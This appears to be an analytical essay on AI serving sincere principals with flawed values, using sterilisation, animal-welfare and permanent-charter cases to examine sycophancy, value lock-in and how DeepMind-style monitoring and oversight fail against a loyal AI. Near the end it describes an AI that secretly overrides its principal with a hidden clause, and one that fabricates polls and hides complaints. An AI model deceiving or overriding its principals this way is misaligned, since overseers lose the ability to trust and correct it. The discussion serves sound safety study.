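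He seems to be right about the techniques. A method that stops an AI from hiding insider trades would do nothing about a board that is proud of its list. The claim about urgency is more doubtful, because asking what people want becomes more urgent as engineers get better at intent alignment.

### Sincere principals want to do what is right

Sincere principals pose a more serious difficulty for the narrow definition because, unlike malicious ones, they want to do the right thing. If an AI is supposed to do what the board wants, and the board wants to do right by children, then perhaps the AI should refuse to sterilise anyone. Intent alignment and value alignment would then require the same thing of an AI with a sincere principal. Someone made a related point to Cotra in the discussion thread *new blog planned obsolescence*, calling the line between "generically good" and "outer aligned" rather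 vague. An AI is outer aligned if the goal its developers give it matches what they want, and most developers presumably want things to go well.

Christiano's account of alignment as trying to do what someone wants sharpens this difficulty. Suppose an assistant buys his employer apples because he thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges. He is still aligned, because he is trying to do what she wants, which philosophers would call doing so *de dicto* but not *de re*. The same distinction applies to the board's wishes. Its members want to do what is right, and they mistakenly believe that sterilisation is right. An AI that knew sterilisation was wrong could claim to serve their deeper wish by refusing.

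But the board has its own idea of what is right, and it wants an AI that will act on that idea. If the AI refused on the grounds that the board most deeply wants whatever is right, the members would sincerely say that it had misunderstood them. The founder in C also cares about the content of her charter, which would only need to tell people to do what is right if that were all she wanted.

Some principals might really leave it to the AI to work out what is right. A dying millionaire could tell an AI to spend her money on whatever is morally best, and mean it. If the AI gave everything to a forced sterilisation programme because she had once spoken well of eugenics, it would have failed her. Whether her AI is intent-aligned depends on ethics, but only because she asked for that.

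### Aligned for whom?

Someone could call the board's AI misaligned without settling ethical questions by saying for whom it is misaligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) draws on the economics of delegation to describe three ways an AI can be misaligned. Its formal objective may not match what people want from it. People may lack the information to see what it is doing. Or it may serve some people's goals at the expense of others'. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

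LaCroix uses predictive policing to illustrate a bad objective. The police want to know where crimes will happen, but the software learns from arrest records, which show where the police have been. It sends officers back to the same streets, where they make more arrests, and the next version learns from those. The board's AI doesn't have this problem, because it finds the people the board wants to find. It also reports honestly, so the board doesn't lack information. It is misaligned only because it serves the board at the expense of the patients.

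LaCroix calls the people who build, run, use or profit from an AI its shareholders, and the people it affects its stakeholders. In these terms, the board's AI is aligned for its shareholders and misaligned for many of its stakeholders. This seems the best way to use "misaligned" in case A, because it acknowledges the patients' complaint and even a board member could accept it as a description.

The board could accept that its AI is misaligned for its patients, because this doesn't imply that the board is wrong. A tax office's AI is misaligned for people who evade tax, and an AI that secretly deleted the patients' files would be misaligned for the board. This would not trouble LaCroix, who thinks it makes no sense to speak of a sufficiently complex system as completely aligned for everyone, and who doesn't regard alignment as a search for the "correct" values. So he supports the objection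 only in part. He would agree that the board's AI is misaligned for its patients, but nearly every AI that makes important decisions is misaligned for somebody.

Case B fits his scheme less well because his principals are all human. The ministry's AI might be aligned for every shareholder and stakeholder while the hens suffer. One could count the hens as stakeholders, but case B leaves open whether they should be. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the goals and well-being of others.

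LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, meaning who chooses an AI's objectives, who can inspect it and who can contest what it does. Patients with real power to contest the board's decisions would have prevented much of the harm in A, even if no board member had changed his mind. LaCroix doubts that agreeing on a fair procedure would be enough, because people with more power and expertise will have more influence over how it works. In Sweden, for example, the parties in parliament largely agreed on the sterilisation laws, but nobody had to ask the patients who came under the 1934 law.

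### Where flattery begins

Flawed values and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues count sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as misalignment. In an experiment they cite, users asked an AI to comment on an argument and said whether they liked it, and the AI's assessment tended to match their opinion. The AI may have learned this in training, because the people who rated its answers preferred those that matched their own views.

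Suppose a board member asks the AI whether there is any good objection to the criteria. The AI can identify a powerful one: a patient who must agree to surgery before she can go home hasn't agreed freely. If it tells the board that the criteria are sound, it deceives its principal and so no longer serves faithfully. It also fails the test of intrinsic reasons, because a careful board wants to hear objections and would not endorse an answer given to please it.

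The AI flatters the board if it withholds an objection it knows the board would want to hear, even if it doesn't know the truth about morality. If it raises the objection and the board goes ahead after considering it carefully, the AI can keep serving the board faithfully, and the harm comes from the board's values. The AI also isn't flattering anyone if it has absorbed the assumptions of the 1930s so thoroughly that no objection occurs to it.

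An AI's silence is harder to classify. Perhaps nobody asked it for objections, and an assistant that raised a moral question about every letter would quickly become annoying. Christiano discusses the similar problem of when an AI should ask its principal what they want, and suggests that an aligned AI would weigh how important the decision is to the principal, how confident the AI is, and how annoying the question would be. By that standard, an AI could reasonably keep quiet about the wording of a form but not about thousands of operations.

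Some people would rather not hear objections, like those who Dai expects will ask an AI to quiet their moral doubts. An AI that flatters them on request may be intent-aligned, since it does what they want, but they aren't sincere principals because they aren't taking reasonable care. A developer might also train an AI to flatter because flattery brings customers back. The AI isn't misaligned by DeepMind's test, since the developer endorses the flattery, even though it deceives a board that wanted the truth.

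A board that trains an AI by rewarding the answers it likes could end up with an AI that flatters it or one that agrees with it. Both would give the board the same answer, but an engineer could try to tell them apart by adapting the experiment with the arguments. She could ask about the criteria once as a supporter of sterilisation and once as an opponent. If the AI changes its verdict to suit her, it is probably flattering the board too. If it approves of the criteria both times, it may have adopted the board's values.

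## How much harm a sincere error can do through AI

Sincere errors can do great damage even without AI. In Sweden, mostly well-meaning people were responsible for about 21,000 coerced or nearly coerced sterilisations, or about 500 a year.

When an error does steady harm, the total is the yearly harm multiplied by the number of years before someone corrects the error. An AI that faithfully serves a sincere principal could increase both. It could raise the yearly harm by carrying out plans that reluctant people would have slowed, or by giving its principal new powers faster than anyone learns to use them well. It could delay correction by finding persuasive arguments for what the principal already believes, or by making the results hard to change.

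### Plans without reluctant subordinates

Governments have always had to work through people who may not share their aims. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) predicts that this will change. (Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI.) If AGI systems loyal to a government did all its essential work, the government would no longer depend on officials who might stall or soldiers who might join a coup.

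How much this adds depends on how many people were holding back. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 per cent of Swedish institution doctors had applied for every sterilisation the criteria allowed, another 40 per cent for half of them, and the rest for none. If each doctor had the same number of eligible patients, 60 per cent of those patients would have faced an application. An AI that drafted every application would raise this to 100 per cent, an increase of two-thirds. The effect is therefore largest for plans that many people would refuse to carry out. The food ministry in B would gain much less, since farms and slaughterhouses have never had much trouble finding staff.

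In case A, surgeons could also still refuse to operate, and the board would need a way to replace them.

Reluctant people obstruct good plans too. An official who dislikes a minority can delay its members' benefit payments for months, whereas an AI would pay them on time. But a doctor who refuses to send a patient for sterilisation has usually met her. His refusal might make the board wonder whether something is wrong, and the board would lose that warning if an AI did his paperwork.

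### Power that arrives before the judgement to use it

In 2018 Dai described how even aligned AI could damage people's values without anyone intending it. He compared human values to machine-learning systems, which often work well in situations like those they were trained on and fail badly elsewhere. AI could bring so much power so quickly, or such unfamiliar choices, that people's moral development can't keep up and their values give "essentially random answers". Dai acknowledged that new technology would cause some of this without AI, but he worried that AI would speed up technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

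Sweden took about forty years to replace its sterilisation laws. If AI made new capabilities arrive ten times faster, but people still needed forty years to change their minds about something like sterilisation, a government would acquire four centuries' worth of new capabilities before it corrected the mistake.

Some of these capabilities would raise questions that existing moral traditions don't address. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers a society that can create vast numbers of digital minds. If the law treats them as software, their owners may leave them far worse off than they could be. If the law gives them full rights, including the vote, they may multiply until they outvote everybody else, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially worth preserving. A careful government could make either mistake because neither choice is obviously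 the cautious one.

One commenter on Dai's post was less worried. He thought people's quick moral reactions may be hopeless in strange situations, but that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai largely agreed about the long run. He replied that in the short and medium run explicit reasoning is often wrong, and that perhaps only a few people are good enough at it to reach the right answer eventually.

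### Persuasive arguments for what the principal already believes

Researchers can fool an image classifier with an adversarial example, such as a photograph altered so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Dai suspects that human values have similar weak points. An AI that tries to find out what people like most could in effect be searching for these weak points. It might produce irresistible entertainment, or it might answer a request for help with a moral question with arguments that are "wrong but extremely persuasive".

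This differs from flattery because the AI may be honest. Suppose an official in the food ministry wants to know whether she may ignore animals. Her AI generates 1,000 arguments on both sides, only 5 of them sound. She is a good judge, so each sound argument has a 90 per cent chance of convincing her, and each unsound one has a 10 per cent chance. On average she will accept 4 or 5 sound arguments and about 100 unsound ones, so roughly 96 per cent of the arguments that convince her are unsound. If half of the 1,000 had been sound, only 10 per cent of the arguments that convinced her would have been unsound.

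The official would be safe if her AI could discard unsound arguments before she saw them. It could check each step of an argument in arithmetic, but people don't agree on how to check one in moral philosophy. If the AI selects arguments by how well they convince her, it will mostly select for qualities other than soundness.

People have some protection because their intuitions and reasoning can check each other. When the two conflict, a person feels confused and may stop. Dai thinks this often works against manipulation by other people, though he mentions Nazism and cults as cases where it failed. He doubts that it would withstand a capable AI. It also fails when intuition and reasoning are wrong in the same direction. A board member who already feels that society comes before the individual will feel no conflict when a clever argument supports that view.

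Other people's AI systems could also change a principal's values on purpose. Dai expects attack to be easier than defence, because an attacker can easily measure whether the target has accepted a new belief, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion. Refusing all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also end a person's moral development. People who are sure they are right will mind that loss less. The founder in C could tell her AI to block every message that might weaken her faith, but an official who suspects she is wrong about animals needs to hear from people who disagree.

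Sincere people may also manipulate others. Dai wrote that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values are very likely wrong, such as those who care only about the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. The sterilisation board could use much the same reasoning to defend how it treated its patients.

### Beliefs that return as evidence

An AI may seem to give its principal a second opinion when it is only repeating what the principal and people like him already think. An AI trained on the board members' own textbooks, for example, would add very little by agreeing with them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people overlook this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

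In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate the same number. Each person takes noisy measurements and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines these estimates and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimate, so they count that estimate twice and become too confident. The AI then includes this excess confidence in its next report.

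Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this product is less than 1, old opinions fade, new measurements outweigh them, and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is greater than 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence can, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has zero probability of settling on the truth. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for this to happen. One person with a private AI would be safer, because *a* × *b* would have to exceed 1, which requires at least one of the two to give more weight to the other's belief than to its own.

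Nobody in the model is malicious, and the AI doesn't flatter anyone. People's only error is misunderstanding where the AI's opinion came from, which even a careful person could easily do. But the model is about a question with a right answer that everyone can measure, and we have no such measurement for whether a patient's refusal outweighs society's interest. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a summary less as the group behind it grows, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

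They then ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, in place of people. Each copy started with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round it consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all the opinions. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme, about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic the average began near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly every copy was close to 0.9. The experimenters had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and people are probably more stubborn than language models instructed in this way.

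The evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active individual users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

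They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. It is even weaker evidence about flawed values, because someone who writes about fewer moral topics may hold the same opinions as before, and no more firmly. The model shows how careful people could become sure of something false, but the data don't show that anyone has.

### Making the error permanent

People can recover from a false belief as long as they can still act on a better one later. AGI could make that correction impossible. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

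Preserving the values is the easy part. If each copy of a charter has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, the chance that most copies are damaged is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. Storing the copies in different places keeps a single fire or earthquake from damaging them all. The founder in C could also discuss hundreds of unclear cases with an AI while she is alive, and the AI could then rule on new ones as she would have.

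Keeping the AI loyal is harder, since what it learns over the centuries might change its values. An institution could start a fresh copy with the original values whenever a difficult case comes up, or let many copies vote. As a last resort, it could forbid any reasoning that might change the AI's values, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

Much of what ended past regimes might not threaten such an institution. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders die and their successors have other ideas, whereas an AI doesn't age. Ageing may matter less than it seems, though. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would keep power only four years longer without ageing.

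The founder's small community has no such protection from outsiders, and a neighbouring state could end her charter in a week. Her creed would be far more dangerous if most of the world's military and economic powers adopted it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with that backing could defend itself indefinitely, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation. They are less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, and they accept that hardly anyone may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

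Their argument assumes that someone has found a way to make AI reliably pursue the values it is given. Technical success at alignment therefore increases this danger. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways AI could help bring about a totalitarian regime.

A sincere principal might have good reasons to want permanence, such as protecting human rights or banning weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some stability may be necessary to stop worse people from locking in worse values. Lock-in could also happen gradually. A government might secure its institutions for a few decades, then for a few centuries, without ever deciding to make them permanent. The government could reduce this danger by protecting its institutions against all changes except those that come from voting or moral reflection. The founder did the opposite when she told her AI to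 block amendments.

### How much of the future an error could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single moral mistake could remove most of the future's potential value, even in a world that seems wonderful to the people living in it. They score futures on a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve is 1. A future scores one half if it is as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between the two.

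Most people would be delighted with a future in which a hundred billion happy people live free and at peace on a restored Earth, but it could still fall far short of what is possible. Perhaps there should have been many more people, or perhaps what they enjoy isn't what is best for them. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

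Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be the product of several factors, which would explain how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose there are five factors: happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of animals and the treatment of digital minds. A well-meaning society might get each of them 70 per cent right. It would then achieve 0.7 to the power of 5, or about 17 per cent, of the possible value, compared with 70 per cent if value were the average of the five.

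| How well the society does on the five factors | Value if they multiply | Value if they average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on all five | 17% | 70% |
| 100% on four, 70% on one | 70% | 94% |
| 100% on four, 0% on one | 0% | 80% |

The conclusion depends on multiplying the factors, which means success on one can't make up for failure on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer this as a toy model and support it with examples. A world of happy, free clones seems to lack something important, and so does a life that goes well except for constant pain. These examples suggest that averaging the factors is wrong, but they don't show that the loss is as steep as multiplication implies. Someone might reasonably think the world of clones achieves half of what is possible.

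In the essay's version of the model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 3 per cent. But the factors may not be independent, since a society that thinks carefully about animals will probably also think carefully about digital minds. If all five always had the same value, the average would rise to 1/6.

The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, which *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls a major mistake. Case B might lead to such a future if animal suffering on the farms outweighs everything else. Allowing negative factors wouldn't solve the problem, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so two disasters together would count as good. One could instead count the good and bad parts of a future separately and subtract the bad from the good. Moorhouse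 and MacAskill point out that, on some views of this kind, putting even a tiny share of resources to bad uses would remove most of the future's value.

A future can score low without anyone suffering. According to one comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren. The present world without its harm and pain might also be worth only a tiny fraction. If a society stays small when it could have filled a galaxy, the people who might have lived there never exist, unlike the sterilisation board's victims. The argument from multiplied factors is therefore stronger evidence that sincere errors could waste an enormous opportunity than that they would hurt people on the same scale.

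### Whether reflection, advice and trade would correct it

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses aeroplanes to introduce the case that people could reach an excellent future even if it is a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them.

AI could help well-intentioned people correct their flawed values. Much moral disagreement may come from factual disagreement or from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out, and AI advisers could correct both. They could also simulate what a person would conclude after a million years of thought, from many different starting points. A board that used its AI this way might give up sterilisation in a week rather than forty years, and so do correspondingly less harm.

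Reflection could correct flawed values only if people wanted to reflect, and politicians usually choose advisers who already share their outlook. Even people who did reflect might not agree, and those who started with similar views could end up far apart if they reflected for long enough. Forethought argues that if there are moral facts, they may strike most people as so alien that knowing them wouldn't change how people act. If there are none, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would reach the same conclusions.

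Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. That is discouraging for the idea that greater wealth might make people more generous because they will eventually run out of things to buy for themselves.

Trade can work even if people never agree. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. Suppose the food ministry could give its hens twice the space by giving up 2 per cent of its eggs. People who care about hens could pay for the lost eggs and add a little extra. The ministry would feed more people, and the hens would be better off even though the officials still gave them no weight. On a larger scale, people who want a comfortable, familiar utopia could have the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to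 people with more ambitious plans.

The patients in case A had little to offer the board, and the people who will live under the founder's charter haven't been born yet. A minority needs something to trade, so a small group that held all the power could ignore everybody else's values. Bargaining also makes threats profitable. A ministry that knew how much some people cared about hens could threaten to treat the hens worse unless it was paid. Weighing all this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it might be to between 5 and 10 per cent, which still leaves at least nine-tenths of the possible value lost.

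Errors might also correct themselves if people whose values are already close to good ones tend to move closer. Dai considers this possibility in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, which starts from Christiano's argument about corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps people correct it. An AI that has learned a distorted version of someone's values will usually pass the distortion on to any AI it builds. A corrigible AI will instead try to build systems that share the person's actual values, even if it hasn't fully learned them yet, so small errors tend to shrink.

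But a corrigible AI corrects its errors using the person it serves as the standard. The founder's AI would understand her creed, including its flaw, better every year, and only she could lead it away from the flaw. In 2018 Christiano suggested that an AI could be corrigible by someone other than the people in charge, such as an idealised version of them. Dai replied that even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe.

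### Whether the problem can wait

Dai also asked in 2018 why AI safety researchers had paid so little attention to the weaknesses of human values. Christiano agreed in the comments that people can behave badly by their own idealised standards, and said he sometimes worked on the problem. But he thought the possible solutions had little in common with those for security flaws in machine learning.

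He described their remaining disagreement as "mild" and "quantitative". It was about the value of extra work on each problem, meaning the problem's importance multiplied by how much a little extra work would achieve. If flawed values were twice as important as intent alignment, for example, but an extra year of work on them achieved a quarter as much, the year would be better spent on intent alignment. Christiano supported other people's work on human values, but he had spent years on intent alignment and thought he was much better placed to continue that work.

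The analogy with machine learning made the problem look larger to Dai. He had thought of human values as having something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He came to think that people might behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it. He may be right, but that would not make the problem any easier to work on. In 2025, a reply under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, still described the problem's tractability as unclear.

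Another researcher in the discussion suggested leaving the problem to the future, assuming that safety work can keep pace with AI's abilities. Waiting would be reasonable for an error like Sweden's, but not for the founder's charter. Later members couldn't correct the charter, and they might not want to if her AI had also given them persuasive arguments for the creed.

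## What safeguards chosen by intent do with a sincere principal

In C, later members can't correct the founder's charter, so any safeguard for them has to work before the AI starts enforcing the charter. Suppose the founder buys the AI from a company that follows DeepMind's plan in full and has no objection to her creed. She has a clean record and explains openly what she wants. Harm to one community is far too small to count as what Shah and colleagues call severe harm, but the company would treat her the same way if her charter covered a continent.

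### A customer who passes every check

The table shows how the founder fares under the main measures against misuse.

| Measure | Purpose | What happens with the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | To find out whether the model could help someone do severe harm | The tests cover such things as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while her charter mostly needs a good lawyer's skills |
| Refusal training | To teach the model to turn down harmful requests | Her request resembles ordinary legal work |
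| Vetting | To keep dangerous abilities for trusted users and uses | She passes |
| Monitoring | To catch people who try to reach those abilities improperly | She has nothing to hide and does nothing suspicious |
| Security for the model's weights | To stop thieves from taking the model and stripping out its safeguards | She is a paying customer |
| Hardening society | To repair weak points, such as software flaws in infrastructure, before attackers find them | She attacks nothing |
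| Red-teaming | To see whether a determined attacker could get past the other measures | The testers imitate attackers, so they have no reason to try her request |

Several of these measures would stop her if the company used them that way, and there is no technical obstacle to doing so. The company could train the model to refuse any request to enforce a charter that nobody can amend, and set its monitors to flag customers who ask for one. But someone at the company would first have to decide that such charters are harmful. Under the plan, staff think about what a bad actor might do, which gives them no reason to consider that question.

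Vetting users makes the problem slightly worse, because a company that reserves its most capable models for people of good character would give the founder a more capable enforcer than it would give a stranger.

Security could make matters much worse. Suppose that a century after her death, some members discover the flaw in the creed. The AI blocks their amendment, so they try to access its weights and retrain it. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own authority, with good reason, since a thief could remove many of its safeguards by fine-tuning. Here the same limits keep out the only people trying to repair the charter, and security staff would have trouble telling them from thieves.

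### An overseer who approves of the flaw

Shah and colleagues rely first on good oversight to guard against misalignment. Under their principle of informed oversight, an AI isn't misaligned if its overseers know everything it knows and "always correctly endorse" its outputs.

They give the example of a plan with harmful side effects. An overseer asks the AI to describe the main ones, and it either answers honestly or hides them, in which case the dishonesty should appear somewhere in its internal processing. The founder's AI honestly tells her that people born in two hundred years will live under rules they had no part in making and can't change. She approves, because this is what she asked for. She now knows what the AI knows, but her endorsement is correct only by her own standards. Nothing in the AI's internal processing would reveal the problem, because the error is hers.

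Informed oversight was meant only to rule out misalignment, so this doesn't refute it. But the other measures against misalignment depend on the same overseer.

One of them, amplified oversight, looks more promising. Two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. The aim is for her verdict to be as good as it would be if she understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. One copy might well find the flaw that the founder and her critics missed, and the judge might recognise it when she saw it. If she doesn't, the method could backfire, because a copy that criticises the creed earns no reward if it fails to convince her, and after enough rounds of training the model would probably stop raising such criticisms.

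Shah and colleagues note that people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions, and suggest that researchers could model these biases and correct for them. That could work for a judge who is bad at arithmetic, because researchers can work out the right answers and measure her errors. To correct the founder's judgement of her own creed, researchers would need an agreed standard for values.

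Robust training means looking for situations in which a model departs from what its overseers want, and training it on those too. This would give the founder an AI that applies her creed more reliably to cases she never imagined. If training fails, engineers fall back on treating the AI as an untrusted employee. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything the AI does and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Neither would flag a loyal AI. The company could also argue that its system is safe because supervisors would notice harmful outputs and correct them. But the founder sees no harm in the outputs she notices, and after her death nobody has the authority to correct anything.

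The most useful measures for C are among what Shah and colleagues call safer design patterns. Developers can train an AI to tell the user what it is doing, check with the user before any important and irreversible action, and pause if the user is unexpectedly unhappy. If the user is the founder, the AI will ask whether she really wants a permanent charter, and she will say yes. But if the company treats whoever lives under the charter at the time as the user, the AI will stop enforcing it when members start to protest. The company has to decide who counts as the user, and it can't do that by asking who has bad intentions.

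Shah and colleagues say that governance is needed alongside technical measures and is at least as important. They add that methods for aligning a model with any target would let regulators hold AI to requirements that are hard to state precisely. A regulator could use these methods to keep every AI-run charter open to amendment, but the founder could also use them to prevent any change to hers.

### Sincere people treated as a threat

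The members who tried to retrain the founder's AI meant well, and the guards treated them as intruders. A dispute about who should work at AI companies raises a similar problem. In September 2026, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warned that utilitarians at these companies endanger humanity. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, although its text says "we". (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members lean towards utilitarianism.)

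The essay's argument goes roughly like this.

1. According to total utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, and it doesn't matter which species has it.
2. AI systems may become sentient, and may get far more wellbeing than humans do out of the same resources.
3. In that case, total utilitarianism favours giving them nearly everything.
4. Many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism.
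5. So if they had to choose, some of them might risk human extinction for the sake of AI wellbeing.

For premise 3, the essay cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise giving such AIs 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. Premise 4 is harder to establish. The researcher Andrew Critch has estimated that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but that is one person's estimate. Much of the other evidence is about who founded which organisation, who shared a house and who married whom. It shows that AI executives know effective altruists, but not what they would do if human survival were at stake.

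The step to 5 is also uncertain, because people who find a theory convincing often refuse to follow it to the end. According to the essay, perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, and the danger would probably come from a gamble. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of every part of society, but some employees believe that AIs would govern better. Those employees might release AIs that could take over, and accept some risk that humanity doesn't survive.

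AI Frontiers says that utilitarians aren't all bad people but are "at least misled", and it calls their influence a "severe insider threat". These descriptions are compatible, since an insider's access can make him dangerous whatever his motives. But the essay also proposes that once AI can do most of the work of developing AI, the US government might block utilitarians' influence within AI companies, which is treatment governments usually reserve for spies.

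Screening people by their beliefs would also catch many who pose no danger. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees lean towards utilitarianism, and 3 of those would defy a public vote. Removing all 300 would remove 297 people who would have respected the vote. It would also miss anyone who would defy the vote for another reason, such as the accelerationists the essay discusses, some of whom want AI to replace humans because it will be more intelligent. A rule that nobody can release a model alone would stop the 3 without anyone having to ask what they believe. But it wouldn't stop a company's leaders, who are the essay's particular concern, from deciding together to release one.

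Utilitarians have several answers. One commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* says effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in charge, because AIs may have no wellbeing, suffer, or build a future that isn't worth having. The same commenter objects that the essay treats impartiality as wrong because its conclusions are unwelcome, and adds that slave-owners wouldn't have welcomed them either. Another says that even someone who wants to create a blissful AI must first solve alignment, since a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal. A third is less sure, because a misaligned AI might look after its own wellbeing very well and wipe out humans along the way.

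According to the essay, some utilitarians worry about human rule, which they call a form of "lock-in". If humans keep all the power and give AI wellbeing no weight, an enormous number of minds could be badly off for as long as this lasts. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he thinks are more likely than humans to get important moral questions right. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

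So each side can see the other as a sincere principal with flawed values. The essay's supporters can compare a utilitarian with a powerful AI to the founder in C, who is kind and thoughtful but about to do something irreversible because of a mistaken ranking. A utilitarian can compare a public that votes for permanent human rule to the food ministry in B, except that the policy affects digital minds instead of hens and has no prospect of changing.

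They could also argue about which mistake would be easier to undo. A public that votes to keep humans in charge can vote again later, but people who hand control to AIs may never get it back. A utilitarian might answer that the AIs would still have no vote when the public reconsidered.

The essay's alternative, commonsense morality and in particular Eigenism, is also disputed. Eigenism holds that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. Hendrycks (2026) developed the theory in *Eigenism* to work out what an AI has reason to care about, given that engineers can copy, pause or merge it. One critic in the forum thread reads a table in that paper as giving the family dog about 75 per cent of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* asks whether the supreme principle of morality could imply that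 you matter 360 billion times more than foreign strangers. A utilitarian would say that Eigenism turns parochial values into a formula. Its defenders can reply that a mother who loves her own child more than a stranger's isn't making a mistake, and that she can still feel compassion for the stranger's child.

Finding out who means harm won't settle any of this, because neither side does.

### Five things the AI could do

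If the company's safeguards don't protect the later members, perhaps the AI should protect them. When the founder asks the AI to enforce her charter for centuries, it has at least five options.

- Comply: it writes the charter and enforces it.
- Inform: it first tells her something she may have overlooked, such as that if she turned out to be wrong, nobody could act on the discovery.
- Help her reflect: it suggests that she live under a draft for a year, or argues with her in the role of someone born under the creed.
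- Decline: it writes the charter but openly refuses to block amendments.
- Override: it pretends to agree, and hides a clause in the charter that lets members change it after she dies.

Informing her costs little, but she has invited criticism for decades, so one more warning may not move her.

Helping the founder reflect could achieve more. In 2018 Christiano thought that faster progress on AI that helps people clarify what they really want could be a "huge win", because a lot of damage might happen before AI can take over designing better systems. But an AI that thinks the creed is wrong could choose the exercises most likely to undermine it, and it would then be directing her reflection. One partial check is to ask whether the AI would suggest the same exercises to a founder whose creed it agreed with.

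The consequences of declining differ greatly across the three cases. In C the founder can still have her charter and appoint people to enforce it. Those people will grow old and have doubts, so the community loses only an unusual kind of permanence. The AI can decline without judging the creed, since it can object to permanence in any charter. In A the board goes back to relying on doctors, some of whom won't cooperate. To decline, the AI needs a moral view, at least about consent. In B people go hungry while the ministry looks for another way to design its farms, and an AI that declined would be weighing their hunger against a disputed claim about hens.

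A company that trains its model to refuse a request also decides the matter for every customer who has no other AI, and the company may be wrong. By comparison, a doctor who won't sterilise her patients affects one hospital.

### The city planners and the hidden clause

Overriding the founder would protect later members even if she could never be persuaded, but it resembles an example of misalignment given by Shah and colleagues. In the example, an AI helping to plan a new city concludes that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It persuades the planners to adopt this, fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints it receives. It knows that most people wouldn't like the plan, but it believes it is acting in their interest and that they would agree "if they knew better".

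Shah and colleagues suggest that an AI might come to behave like this if, in training, it was sometimes rewarded for changing people's minds and learned to distrust human oversight. It would then be trying to get its plan adopted when it should be trying to build a city that people want.

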